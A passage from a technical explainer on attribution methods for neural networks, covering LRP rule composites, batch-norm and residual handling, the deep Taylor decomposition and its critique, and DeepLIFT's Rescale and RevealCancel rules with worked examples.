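The composites do clearly better on small objects, defined as those whose bounding box covers at most a quarter of the image. On Pascal VOC they also do better over all objects. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet, where the composite with α = 1 does slightly worse over all objects than either alpha-beta setting used throughout the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning the parameters, but on ImageNet changing α within the composite makes as much difference as using a composite.

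The single rules also rank differently on the two datasets. LRP-0 does better than z-plus on Pascal VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain the Pascal VOC result by noting that many of its photographs contain several kinds of object, and that the alpha-beta rules tend to highlight all of them. They attribute the ImageNet result to network depth, since they count 21 layers in VGG-16 and 13 in CaffeNet.

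### Pooling, batch normalisation and residual connections

Real networks contain layers that are not weighted sums followed by a ReLU, such as pooling layers, which shrink an image representation by replacing each small region with its largest value or its average. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* sends all the relevance of a maximum to the neuron that supplied it, and spreads the relevance of an average evenly over the region. LRP-0 would treat the maximum the same way, because only one input affects the result, but it would split the relevance of an average in proportion to the input values. If a region contains 3 and 1 and its average has relevance 2, an even split gives 1 to each, while a proportional split gives 1.5 and 0.5.

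Batch normalisation subtracts a running mean from each neuron's sum, divides by a running standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training all of these are constants, so one can merge them into the preceding layer without changing the network's output. If s is the learned scale divided by the standard deviation, μ the mean and t the shift, the merged layer has

w_new = s·w and b_new = s·(b − μ) + t

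Merging the normalisation with the preceding layer can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 4 and −6, which sum to −2, and normalisation adds 3, so the ReLU outputs 1. If we treat the normalisation as a separate layer, the z-plus rule is applied to an input of −2 and a bias of 3, and the bias receives all the relevance. After merging, the contributions are 4, −6 and 3, so the first input receives 4/7 of the relevance. If we instead pass relevance through the normalisation unchanged, the first input receives all of it.

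Pahde and colleagues measured how merging affects the faithfulness of explanations for four image classifiers. They defined faithfulness as the average drop in the class score as they blurred the regions with the most relevance. With a composite of the epsilon and z-plus rules, merging raised faithfulness from 0.26 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 and left it at 0.30 on ResNet-18. With a composite using α = 2 and β = 1, it lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0. Merging usually helps, but not always. It takes more work in DenseNet, where normalisation comes before the ReLU and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues first swap the normalisation with the ReLU, shifting the ReLU's threshold to compensate, and then merge the normalisation into the convolution.

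Residual connections, the defining feature of the ResNet family, carry a layer's input around a block of layers and add it to the block's output. The relevance of the sum then has to be split between the skip connection and the block. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide it in proportion to absolute values. If s is the value from the skip connection and m the value from the block, the skip connection receives

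R · |s| / (|s| + |m|)

and the block receives the rest, so the split conserves relevance. On 100 ImageNet images, the relevance at three depths of ResNet-50 added up to the predicted probability. However, this is the sharing by absolute size that Bach and colleagues rejected for linear models. If s = 3, m = −1 and R = 2, the block receives +0.5 even though it lowered the sum, while LRP-0 would give it −1.

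Otsuki and colleagues compared methods by inserting pixels into a blank image, and deleting them from the original, in order of relevance. Each method's score is the average class probability during insertion minus the average during deletion. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.545, against 0.371 for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, and 0.011 for their baseline version of LRP.

Much of this gain may come from the method's last step, which rounds the heatmap to eight levels, rather than from the residual rule. In a separate test on ImageNet, rounding alone raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Without it, the method scores about the same as Grad-CAM. Splitting the relevance equally between the two branches scored 0.517, so the choice of proportions adds only 0.028. The relevance scores also generally no longer add up to the output after rounding.

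### Choosing rules by appearance or by measurement

Users can choose rules and parameters for every layer, so they can keep trying settings until the heatmap looks convincing. The early literature gives some grounds for this worry. Samek and colleagues' 2016 paper recommends α = 2 and β = 1 partly because these values produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that composites became standard practice based on human observation alone. A heatmap that matches what a person expects to see may explain a good model well, but it may also hide a bad model's flaws.

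Kohlbrenner and colleagues chose the rules by measuring how much relevance fell inside the object's bounding box. Since this criterion favors rules that place relevance on the object, we can't use the resulting heatmaps as evidence that the model ignores the background. They partly address this problem with a check that doesn't involve LRP. Covering the object lowered the correct class's logit more than covering the background did, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption that the model relies more on the object on average, but doesn't establish it for each image.

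In a wider search, Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of the image classifier VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of γ in each, with and without merged normalisation, giving 2,592 settings. High values of γ in the lowest layers did well on faithfulness, localisation and conciseness. Otherwise, the best settings differed between criteria and produced visibly different heatmaps. The heatmap's stability under small changes to the input depended mainly on γ in the lowest layers, while its sensitivity to the chosen class depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers.

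In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed grid with an evolutionary algorithm that tunes the parameters of each layer of VGG-16, using a batch of 64 images. The tuned alpha-beta rule gave more stable and sparser heatmaps than LRP-0 (sparseness of 0.67 against 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their faithfulness results are hard to use because they define the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but report 1.46 for their own method and 2.24 for a competitor. The heatmaps again depended on the target of the search, highlighting the edges of objects when tuned for sparseness and broad regions when tuned for faithfulness or stability.

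Measurement therefore lets others inspect the choice of rules, but someone still has to choose the criterion. Sparseness is close to a measure of how tidy a heatmap looks, so tuning the rules for it does little to address the original worry. Tuning for faithfulness does more, provided the user fixes the rules before looking at the predictions to be explained and reports how results vary under other reasonable settings.

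## Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification of the rules

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe the original choice of LRP rules as mainly heuristic. They propose deriving the rules from Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a chosen point by its value and derivatives there. If the derivation holds, users have a reason other than the look of the heatmap to prefer one rule over another.

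### Expanding around a root point

A root point x̃ is an input on which the output is zero. The first-order expansion around it is

f(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) + ε

where ε stands for everything the first-order terms miss. Each term in the sum is the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the difference between the two contains only the building. A good root removes whatever made the output positive and otherwise stays close to the original.

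In the example network, the root nearest to (2, 1) is (0.6, 0.2), where both hidden neurons are about to switch off. The derivatives on the active side are 1 and 2, so the scores are 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which add up to 3. The output is also zero at (0.3, 0), but both neurons are off there, so every derivative is zero. Expanding around that point therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, and ε equals the whole output. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so ε can be nonzero only if the gradient changes between the root and the input.

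For a large network, finding the nearest root takes a slow iterative search that may fail. Montavon and colleagues tried this search on a small network trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The resulting heatmaps lost a large fraction of the relevance.

*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* adds that a deep network has many roots but few meaningful ones, because networks can behave erratically on inputs that differ even slightly from real data. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the input towards zero always approaches a root, and the expansion there equals gradient×input. But an almost blank image is usually too far from the original to be a useful comparison, and it leads to spurious negative scores. Gradient noise in a deep network also affects any single expansion of the whole function.

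Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this one difficult expansion with an easy one for each neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below and expands that function around one of its roots. A formula gives this root without a search.

### Deriving the z-plus rule for one neuron

Take a ReLU neuron k whose inputs aᵢ are zero or positive and whose bias is zero or negative. Assume that its relevance is its activation times a positive constant, Rₖ = aₖ·cₖ. Multiplying the constant into the weights and the bias gives

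Rₖ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢₖ·cₖ + bₖ·cₖ)

so the relevance behaves like a ReLU neuron too. While it is active, its derivative with respect to input i is wᵢₖ·cₖ.

To find a root, start from the present activations and move in some direction v, so that ãᵢ = aᵢ − t·vᵢ. The neuron's sum starts at zₖ and falls by t·Σⱼ vⱼ·wⱼₖ. It reaches zero when

t = zₖ / Σⱼ vⱼ·wⱼₖ

The message to input i is the derivative multiplied by the distance that the input moved:

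Rᵢ←ₖ = wᵢₖ·cₖ · t·vᵢ = (vᵢ·wᵢₖ / Σⱼ vⱼ·wⱼₖ) · Rₖ

The last step uses zₖ·cₖ = Rₖ. The bias is the same at both points, so it cancels and receives no relevance.

The z-plus rule follows from setting vᵢ = aᵢ for inputs with positive weights and vᵢ = 0 for the rest. We scale down all the positively weighted inputs in the same proportion, leaving the others unchanged, until the neuron is about to switch off. This must happen by the time those inputs reach zero, because the sum then has no positive terms.

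For h1 in the example, only x1 has a positive weight. Lowering it from 2 to 1 gives the root (1, 1), where h1 = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. x1 moved by 1 and has derivative 2, so it receives 2. x2 did not move, so it receives nothing. The root for h2 is (2, 2/3), so x2 receives 3 × 1/3 = 1. The scores are (2, 1), the same as the z-plus rule gave earlier.

Other directions lead to other rules. For h1, with a relevance of 2, they give:

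| Rule | How to reach the root | Root | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus | shrink the positively weighted inputs | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| proportional, bias left out | shrink all inputs towards zero | (0.67, 0.33) | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| w-squared | go to the nearest root | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| z-B, bounds 0 and 3 | move each input towards the bound that lowers the sum | (1.33, 1.67) | 1.33 | 0.67 |

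The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) mentions that the root should keep the zero-order term (the relevance remaining at the root) small. All four roots in the table make this term exactly zero, so the criterion does not help choose between them.

Montavon and colleagues choose a rule by the range of values the inputs can take, which leads them to z-plus for ReLU activations. They also want heatmaps to be "consistent", meaning that the scores conserve the output and are never negative. This excludes the proportional rule, which gives x2 a negative message. But it also assumes that no input counts against the prediction, and x2 does count against h1. Montavon and colleagues accept that consistency, like conservation, doesn't determine the scores, since giving the whole output to the first pixel would satisfy it.

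### The approximation that lets the step be repeated

The derivation assumed that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant. In the example network, this holds exactly for the hidden layer. The output is h1 + h2, and since activations can't be negative, its only root is h1 = h2 = 0. A Taylor expansion at that root gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation, so the constant is 1.

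In a deeper network, we have to make the same assumption again one layer down. After a z-plus step, neuron i has relevance aᵢ·cᵢ with

cᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ⁺ · (aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ·wⱼₖ⁺) · cₖ

This factor depends on the activations, including aᵢ itself. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argued that the factor is nearly constant because two nested sums dilute the effect of aᵢ. Samek and colleagues made the same argument in 2016.

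Suppose x1 and x2 were activations with more layers below them. The z-plus relevance of x1 is 2·x1 − x2 − 1. At (2, 1) this is 2, so the factor is 1, and the approximation replaces the relevance with x1. With x2 still at 1, if x1 rises to 4, the true relevance is 6 and the approximation gives 4. If x1 falls to 1, the true relevance is 0 and the approximation gives 1.

Two inputs hardly dilute a change in one of them, and a layer with hundreds of neurons should dilute it more. But the argument covers a change in one activation, whereas the search for a root changes many activations in the layer below at once. These activations also feed other neurons, all of which affect the factor.

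Montavon and colleagues also tested a version without this approximation, in which they trained a small extra model to predict a neuron's relevance from the activations below it. On a deeper version of their digit network, its heatmaps were about as good as those from the approximation. This suggests the approximation did little harm there, although they judged quality by eye. For large networks, they considered it unreasonable to train a model for every neuron.

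The training-free derivation requires the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, so it doesn't cover the usual composites. With LRP-0 near the output, for example, a hidden neuron can receive negative relevance, but the derivation needs the factor cₖ to be positive. Montavon and colleagues had to depart from the theory when they applied the method to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, whose positive biases violate its assumptions. They let these biases receive relevance.

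Montavon and colleagues found that deep Taylor heatmaps varied less between models and datasets than heatmaps from the older LRP rules. Once tuned, however, the older rules produced sharper heatmaps with very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left the reason for this second result to future work.

### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that explanations from several LRP-style methods, though not DeepLIFT, did not depend on the parameters of later layers. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) looked for flaws in the theory that would allow this.

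They start from the condition that makes a first-order expansion exact in a ReLU network, which is that the root must lie in the same linear region as the input. This means that the gradient is the same at both points and all along some path between them. Outside that region the gradient can be very different, and nothing limits the error. The example network's expansion around (0.3, 0) failed for this reason.

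Sixt and Landgraf then prove that working layer by layer cannot enlarge the region from which the roots may come. At each layer, this region is no larger than the linear region of the network above that layer. A deep network can have many linear regions, so each may be tiny. This undercuts a main motive for the layer-wise approach, which was to make suitable roots easier to find.

Next, they consider roots that stay where they are when the input changes slightly. The derivative of (a − ã) is then 1, so the backward pass multiplies the same derivatives as the chain rule. If the relevance at the root is zero, the result is

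R(x) = ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With a root at zero, this is gradient×input. The scores (1.4, 1.6) from the nearest root of the example network have the same form. A fixed root for each region is allowed and would even save computation, but it brings back the jumps at region boundaries that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to avoid.

The roots behind the z-plus rule move with the input, which affects the relevance passed further down. The z-plus root for h1 at (2, 1) is (1, 1). A root fixed at (1, 1) would send the same messages, 2 to x1 and 0 to x2. But the message to x1 is 2·x1 − 2 with the fixed root and 2·x1 − x2 − 1 under z-plus. The two formulas agree at this input, but only the second depends on x2. If there were another layer below, an exact expansion would use these different slopes and could produce different scores. Since the theory doesn't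 restrict how a root moves, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing the movement.

Even a single neuron leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the root. The point (52, 103) is a root of h1, because 104 − 103 − 1 = 0, and both ReLUs stay active on the way there from (2, 1). Expanding around it gives −100 to x1 and 102 to x2, which add up to h1's relevance of 2. One could exclude this root for being too far away, but z-plus doesn't use the nearest root either. It uses the nearest one on a particular line segment, so choosing the segment amounts to choosing the rule.

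Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions but introduce higher-order terms. Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer adds an order of derivative, so an n-layer network would need nth-order derivatives.

### How often the roots fall outside the region

The training-free method does not guarantee that its roots lie in the right region. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a network with three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights, and zero or negative biases. They calculated the roots for 1,000 random inputs that gave an output above 0.1, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

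Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched for 38.70 per cent of the roots, whereas the theory requires 100 per cent. In 13.85 per cent of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so moving to the root removed none of the output to be explained. LRP-0, the w-squared rule and the z-plus rule also fell short of 100 per cent on the gradient test.

The network was tiny and untrained. The result is enough to refute a general claim that the roots are valid, but it doesn't establish how often they are invalid in trained image classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect more failures in deeper networks because those networks have more regions.

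The percentage could also be off in either direction. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so some of the matching roots may still be invalid. Comparing the whole network's gradient can also reject roots that are valid for one neuron's expansion. In the example network, shrinking both inputs gives h2 the root (0, 0), where h1 is off and the network's gradient has changed. The expansion of h2 is still exact, since −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1.

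### Treating the rules as approximations to be tested

The strongest reply LRP's developers could make is that the rules are useful approximations and should be judged by how well they work. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, which predates the critique, gives similar advice. It recommends the deep Taylor rules as a default. If the heatmaps are unsatisfactory, it suggests trying a larger set of rules and selecting the best by pixel-flipping, a test that removes features in order of relevance and records how fast the output falls. Samek and colleagues also accepted in 2016 that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

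The tutorial also proposes a continuity test, which requires that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. Its example is a small ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2). When the input changes from (3, 2.9) to (2.9, 3), the output is still 3, but the gradient×input scores jump from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The z-plus scores change only from (1.55, 1.45) to (1.45, 1.55).

This is a reasonable answer to the finding about linear regions, since a rule with an inexact derivation can still work well. For z-plus, it also answers the comparison with gradient×input, because the z-plus root moves with the input and the scores change smoothly in this example.

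Selecting a rule by testing it doesn't answer the objection that the theory can justify anything. The test results are then the evidence for the rule, and a derivation that could equally have produced a competing rule adds very little. Sixt and Landgraf object mainly to citing the theory as a reason to trust LRP. They quote a 2022 overview that credits LRP's "theoretical underpinning" with making it trustworthy and robust.

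Such descriptions have continued since the critique. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls LRP "supported by principled theoretical procedures". *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) builds on deep Taylor decomposition to explain models that combine several sensors, but makes more modest use of it. It expands each layer around a reference point and collects everything except the gradient×input terms, including the approximation error, into a single bias term. It presents the choice of root point and the way the bias is shared among the inputs as design decisions.

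## DeepLIFT: contributions as differences from a reference

DeepLIFT distributes only the difference between a network's output and its output on a reference input, such as a black image, whereas LRP distributes the whole output, including whatever the biases added. Shrikumar and colleagues motivate this approach with two situations in which the gradient gives misleading scores.

### Saturation and thresholds

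A network is saturated when more evidence no longer changes its output. The example in the 2017 paper is equivalent to

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2)

In the function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), y is 0 when both inputs are 0. Raising either input to 1 raises y to 1, and raising the other as well has no further effect. At (1, 1) the ReLU's argument is −1, so its slope is 0 and gradient×input is 0 for both inputs. Leave-one-out also gives two zeros, because removing one input leaves y at 1. LRP-0 assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in front of the ReLU, even though y would be 0 without the two inputs. With (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT assigns 1/2 to each input.

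A neuron that is off can carry information for the same reason. In an example from the 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU has activation 2 on the reference and 0 on the actual input, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is zero for both inputs because the ReLU is off. DeepLIFT divides the drop of 0.4 between the two inputs, giving −0.13 to one and −0.27 to the other.

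The other situation is the threshold described earlier, a single ReLU with a bias of −10, where the gradient×input score of x jumps from 0 to about 10. With a reference of 0, the DeepLIFT score of x is the change in the neuron's activation, which is 0 at x = 9.99, 0.01 at x = 10.01 and 2 at x = 12.

### Differences, multipliers and their chain rule

DeepLIFT needs two forward passes, one on the input and one on the reference. The user chooses reference values only for the inputs, and the forward pass supplies them for all the other neurons. If a neuron has activation t on the input and t⁰ on the reference, its difference from reference is

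Δt = t − t⁰

Let x1, …, xₙ be a set of neurons that is just sufficient to compute t. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xᵢ, t), and these must satisfy

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

This property is called summation-to-delta in the paper. It is the same as completeness when the xᵢ are the network's inputs and t is its output.

The scores describe changes from the reference output, so a negative score means that the input pushed the output below its reference value. In their code repository, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the developers warn users against taking a negative score to mean that an input is unimportant. Unimportant inputs have scores near zero.

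To pass contributions through many layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A derivative is the ratio of two infinitesimal changes, and a multiplier is the corresponding ratio for changes of finite size. Multipliers also obey a chain rule. If the inputs xᵢ feed hidden neurons yⱼ, and these feed an output z, then

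m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

This rule preserves the sum. Suppose that summation-to-delta holds from the inputs to each hidden neuron, and from the hidden neurons to the output. Adding up the contributions of the inputs to z gives

Σᵢ m(xᵢ, z)·Δxᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ)·m(yⱼ, z)·Δxᵢ

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) · Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ)·Δxᵢ

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z)·Δyⱼ = Δz

The second line changes the order of summation, as in the proof that LRP conserves relevance. The third line applies summation-to-delta to each hidden neuron and then to the output. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of layers, so a rule for a single layer only has to satisfy summation-to-delta within that layer.

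The 2016 preprint derives the chain rule from a formula that looks even more like LRP. Each neuron inherits a fraction of the contribution of every neuron it feeds:

C(x, t) = Σ_y [C(x, y) / Δy] · C(y, t)

These are the fractions of LRP-0 with differences in place of activations, and they have the same weakness, because the denominator Δy may be close to zero. But C(y, t) equals m(y, t)·Δy, so Δy cancels, and working with multipliers avoids the division.

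A single backward pass computes the multipliers for all inputs, as it does for the gradient. Each pass explains one output, so a model with several outputs needs a separate pass for each output of interest. *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* from tangermeme makes this point about models that predict many properties of a DNA sequence.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

DeepLIFT treats a neuron's weighted sum and its nonlinear function as two separate steps. The Linear rule covers the sum. If y = b + Σ wᵢ·xᵢ, then

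Δy = Σ wᵢ·Δxᵢ

so input i contributes wᵢ·Δxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight. The bias cancels, so DeepLIFT never gives it a score.

The scores still depend on how the network divides its constants between weights and biases. A standard encoding of a DNA letter uses four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Subtracting the same amount from all four weights and adding it to the bias leaves the neuron's output unchanged for any real sequence, but it changes the multipliers. If the weights are 7, 6, 5 and 6 and the reference is all zeros, an A at this position contributes 7 before the mean weight of 6 is subtracted and 1 afterward. The 2016 preprint recommends subtracting the mean because otherwise some positions could get systematically larger scores than others. After the subtraction, the neuron's sum at the all-zero reference also equals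 its average over the four letters.

The Rescale rule covers functions of one variable, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid. If y = f(x), then x is the only thing that can have changed y, so summation-to-delta requires its contribution to be Δy. The multiplier is

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

As Δx approaches zero, this ratio approaches the derivative, wherever the function has one. An implementation can therefore use the derivative when Δx is tiny to avoid dividing by a very small number.

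In the saturated network, the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 on the reference to −1 on the input, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2, although its slope at the input is 0. The weights from each input to the ReLU and from the ReLU to y are all −1, so each input's multiplier is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Since each input changed by 1, each contributes 1/2.

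In the example network, the two forward passes with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 1) give:

| | reference | input | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum in h1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| sum in h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The Rescale multipliers are 2/3 for h1 and 1 for h2. The chain rule combines them with the weights:

m(x1, y) = 2 × 2/3 + (−1) × 1 = 1/3

m(x2, y) = (−1) × 2/3 + 3 × 1 = 7/3

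x1 changed by 2 and x2 by 1, so the contributions are 2/3 and 7/3. They add up to 3, with nothing left over for the bias.

The bias still affects the result because it determines where h1 starts. On the reference, the sum in h1 is 1 below the threshold, so the first unit of its rise only brings it to zero. Rescale accounts for this by shrinking both inputs' contributions by the same factor, from 4 to 8/3 for x1 and from −1 to −2/3 for x2. LRP-0 kept these messages at 4 and −1 and assigned −1 to the bias.

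The contributions 2/3 and 7/3 match the scores LRP gave with the bias left out of the denominator, because both hidden neurons are inactive on the reference. The two calculations differ when a neuron is active on the reference. In the earlier example, a neuron had a bias of 3 and a single input that contributed −1. LRP gave that input a positive score when the bias was left out. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT compares the neuron's activation of 2 with its reference activation of 3, so the input contributes −1.

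### Why Rescale fails on a minimum

Rescale applies one multiplier to everything that enters a nonlinear function. If some inputs push the sum up and others push it down, it scales both by the same factor. The 2017 paper shows what can go wrong with the function min(i1, i2), which a ReLU network can compute as

o = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2)

For the input (5, 3) and the reference (0, 0), i1 − i2 rises from 0 to 2, and so does the ReLU's output, so the multiplier is 1. The ReLU therefore passes on a contribution of 5 from i1 and −3 from i2. The output subtracts both, so i1 gets 5 from its direct connection minus 5 through the ReLU, which is 0, and i2 gets 3.

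If we swap the inputs, the ReLU stays off, its multiplier is 0, and i1 gets the whole output of 3. The rule always attributes the whole output to the smaller input, as do gradient×input and, with the same reference, integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues object that this ignores a dependency between the inputs. i2 affects the ReLU only by cancelling part of i1, so if i1 were 0, the contribution of i2 through the ReLU would be 0.

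Rescale's scores can also still jump. If i1 is 3 and i2 rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the scores switch from (0, 2.99) to (3, 0). The paper claims only to avoid discontinuities caused by biases, and this jump has a different cause. At the reference, the ReLU's input is exactly 0, where its slope changes. When i1 and i2 nearly cancel, a tiny change can switch the multiplier between 0 and 1, and that multiplier scales two large contributions.

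### Separating positive and negative parts with RevealCancel

The RevealCancel rule calculates one multiplier for what pushed a sum up and another for what pushed it down. For a neuron with y = f(x), where x is the weighted sum, it first groups the contributions to x by sign:

Δx = Δx⁺ + Δx⁻

We can get from the reference sum x⁰ to the actual sum by adding the positive part first or the negative part first. When f is nonlinear, the effect of each part depends on this order. RevealCancel takes the average over the two orders:

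Δy⁺ = ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The intermediate values cancel when we add the two lines, which leaves f(x⁰ + Δx) − f(x⁰) = Δy, so summation-to-delta holds. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. (In game theory, this average over orders is the Shapley value of the two parts.)

For the minimum at (5, 3), the positive part of the ReLU's argument is 5 and the negative part is −3. If the positive part comes first, the ReLU goes from 0 up to 5 and then down to 2, so the effects are 5 and −3. If the negative part comes first, it has no effect, because the ReLU is already at 0, and the positive part then raises the ReLU to 2. The average effects over the two orders are 3.5 and −1.5. The output is i1 minus the ReLU, so i1 gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i2 gets 1.5. In general, each input gets half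 the minimum, so the scores no longer jump when the inputs cross.

In the example network, each hidden neuron has one positive and one negative contribution:

| Contribution to the sum | Effect if positive part first | Effect if negative part first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1, +4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x2 to h1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x2 to h2, +3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 to h2, −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

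x1 gets 2.5 − 1 = 3/2 and x2 gets −0.5 + 2 = 3/2.

This division is easier to defend than the one from Rescale. As the opening section showed, each input alone produces an output of 3, yet Rescale gives x2 a contribution 3.5 times that of x1. This is because Rescale uses only the final state, in which x2 contributes strongly to h2 while part of x1 is used up getting h1 over its threshold.

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron passes on its own positive and negative parts, so the Linear rule needs to group them again. It puts both parts in the same group, chosen by the sign of the neuron's total contribution. For example, if another layer followed h1, whose difference of 2 consists of 2.5 and −0.5, a neuron in that layer with a positive weight on h1 would count both parts as positive.

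Grouping by the total is undefined when the total is 0. At (3, 5) in the minimum network, the ReLU outputs 0 on both the reference and the input, so its difference is 0, but RevealCancel splits this difference into 1.5 and −1.5. Giving such a neuron a multiplier of zero would satisfy summation-to-delta but discard both parts and return all the credit to i1. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore send half of each part to the positive group and half to the negative group. With this convention, both scores at (3, 5) are again 1.5.

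RevealCancel only reveals cancellation between the positive and negative groups, and contributions with the same sign still share one multiplier. In the saturated network at (3, 1), both inputs lower the ReLU's argument, so there is no positive part and RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale, 3/4 and 1/4. But either input alone would have raised the output from 0 to 1, so one could argue for an equal split, as with the minimum.

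### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel can also assign contributions at a neuron that is off on both the input and the reference. Consider a ReLU with a bias of −10 whose inputs contribute 12 and −5. The sum is −3, so the neuron is off, as it is on an all-zero reference. Its difference from the reference is therefore 0, and Rescale assigns no contribution to either input. The positive part alone would have raised the activation to 2, so RevealCancel gives it a contribution of ½ × 2 = 1 and gives the negative part −1.

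This is useful if the −5 comes from evidence that suppressed a real signal, because the two scores then reflect something that happened in the network. But if the neuron detects a pattern and uses a threshold to filter out weak matches, the scores bring back the noise that the threshold was meant to remove. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale in the second case. On DNA sequences, where they think the convolutional layers may detect short patterns, they found less noise with Rescale in those layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer above them. On handwritten digits, they got better results with RevealCancel throughout.

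The Kundaje Lab made the mixed setting the default for genomics. DeepLIFT users therefore have to choose a rule for each layer, as LRP users do with composites, but from fewer options. The argument for using Rescale in the lower layers depends on an interpretation of what those layers compute, and someone explaining a new model would have to check whether that interpretation holds for it.

### Explaining the logit and centring over classes

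Shrikumar and colleagues explain the logit because explaining a probability can halve the score of an input that hasn't changed, as the sigmoid example in the opening section showed. This happens because summation-to-delta requires the contributions to add up to the change in probability. With a reference probability of 0.5, that change can be an increase of at most 0.5, however strong the evidence is.

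Under Rescale, the sigmoid multiplies every contribution to the logit by the same number, which is 0.5/100 = 0.005 when the logit is 100 and 0.0025 when it is 200. The ranking of the inputs within one prediction therefore stays the same, and the problem arises only when we compare scores between predictions.

Software packages differ in whether they explain the logit or the probability. By default, Kundaje Lab's software targets the logit, and the R package innsight, by Koenen and Wright, ignores the last activation function. The *DeepLift* documentation for Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, uses a classifier that returns class probabilities as its example. Anyone who copies the example explains a probability unless they first remove the softmax from the model.

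For a softmax, the 2017 paper applies the correction over classes described earlier directly to the contributions. If C(x, cᵢ) is the contribution of x to the logit of class i, and there are n classes, the corrected contribution is

C′(x, cᵢ) = C(x, cᵢ) − (1/n)·Σⱼ C(x, cⱼ)

A feature that contributes 5, 3 and 1 to three logits then scores 2, 0 and −2. Although the feature raised the second logit by 3, it scores 0 for that class because it raised the first logit by 2 more and the third by 2 less.

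Centring the contributions gives the same result as centring the final weights, as the 2016 preprint does, because each contribution to a logit is linear in those weights. After centring, the scores for class i add up to the change in its logit minus the average change over all logits, instead of the change in its logit alone. Centring doesn't change the difference between a feature's scores for two classes, so a user who only wants to know why the network scored one class higher than another can skip it.

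### Max operations, recurrent networks and later software

Shrikumar and colleagues listed three open questions at the end of the 2017 paper: how to find a good reference from data, how to propagate importance through operations that take a maximum, and how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step.

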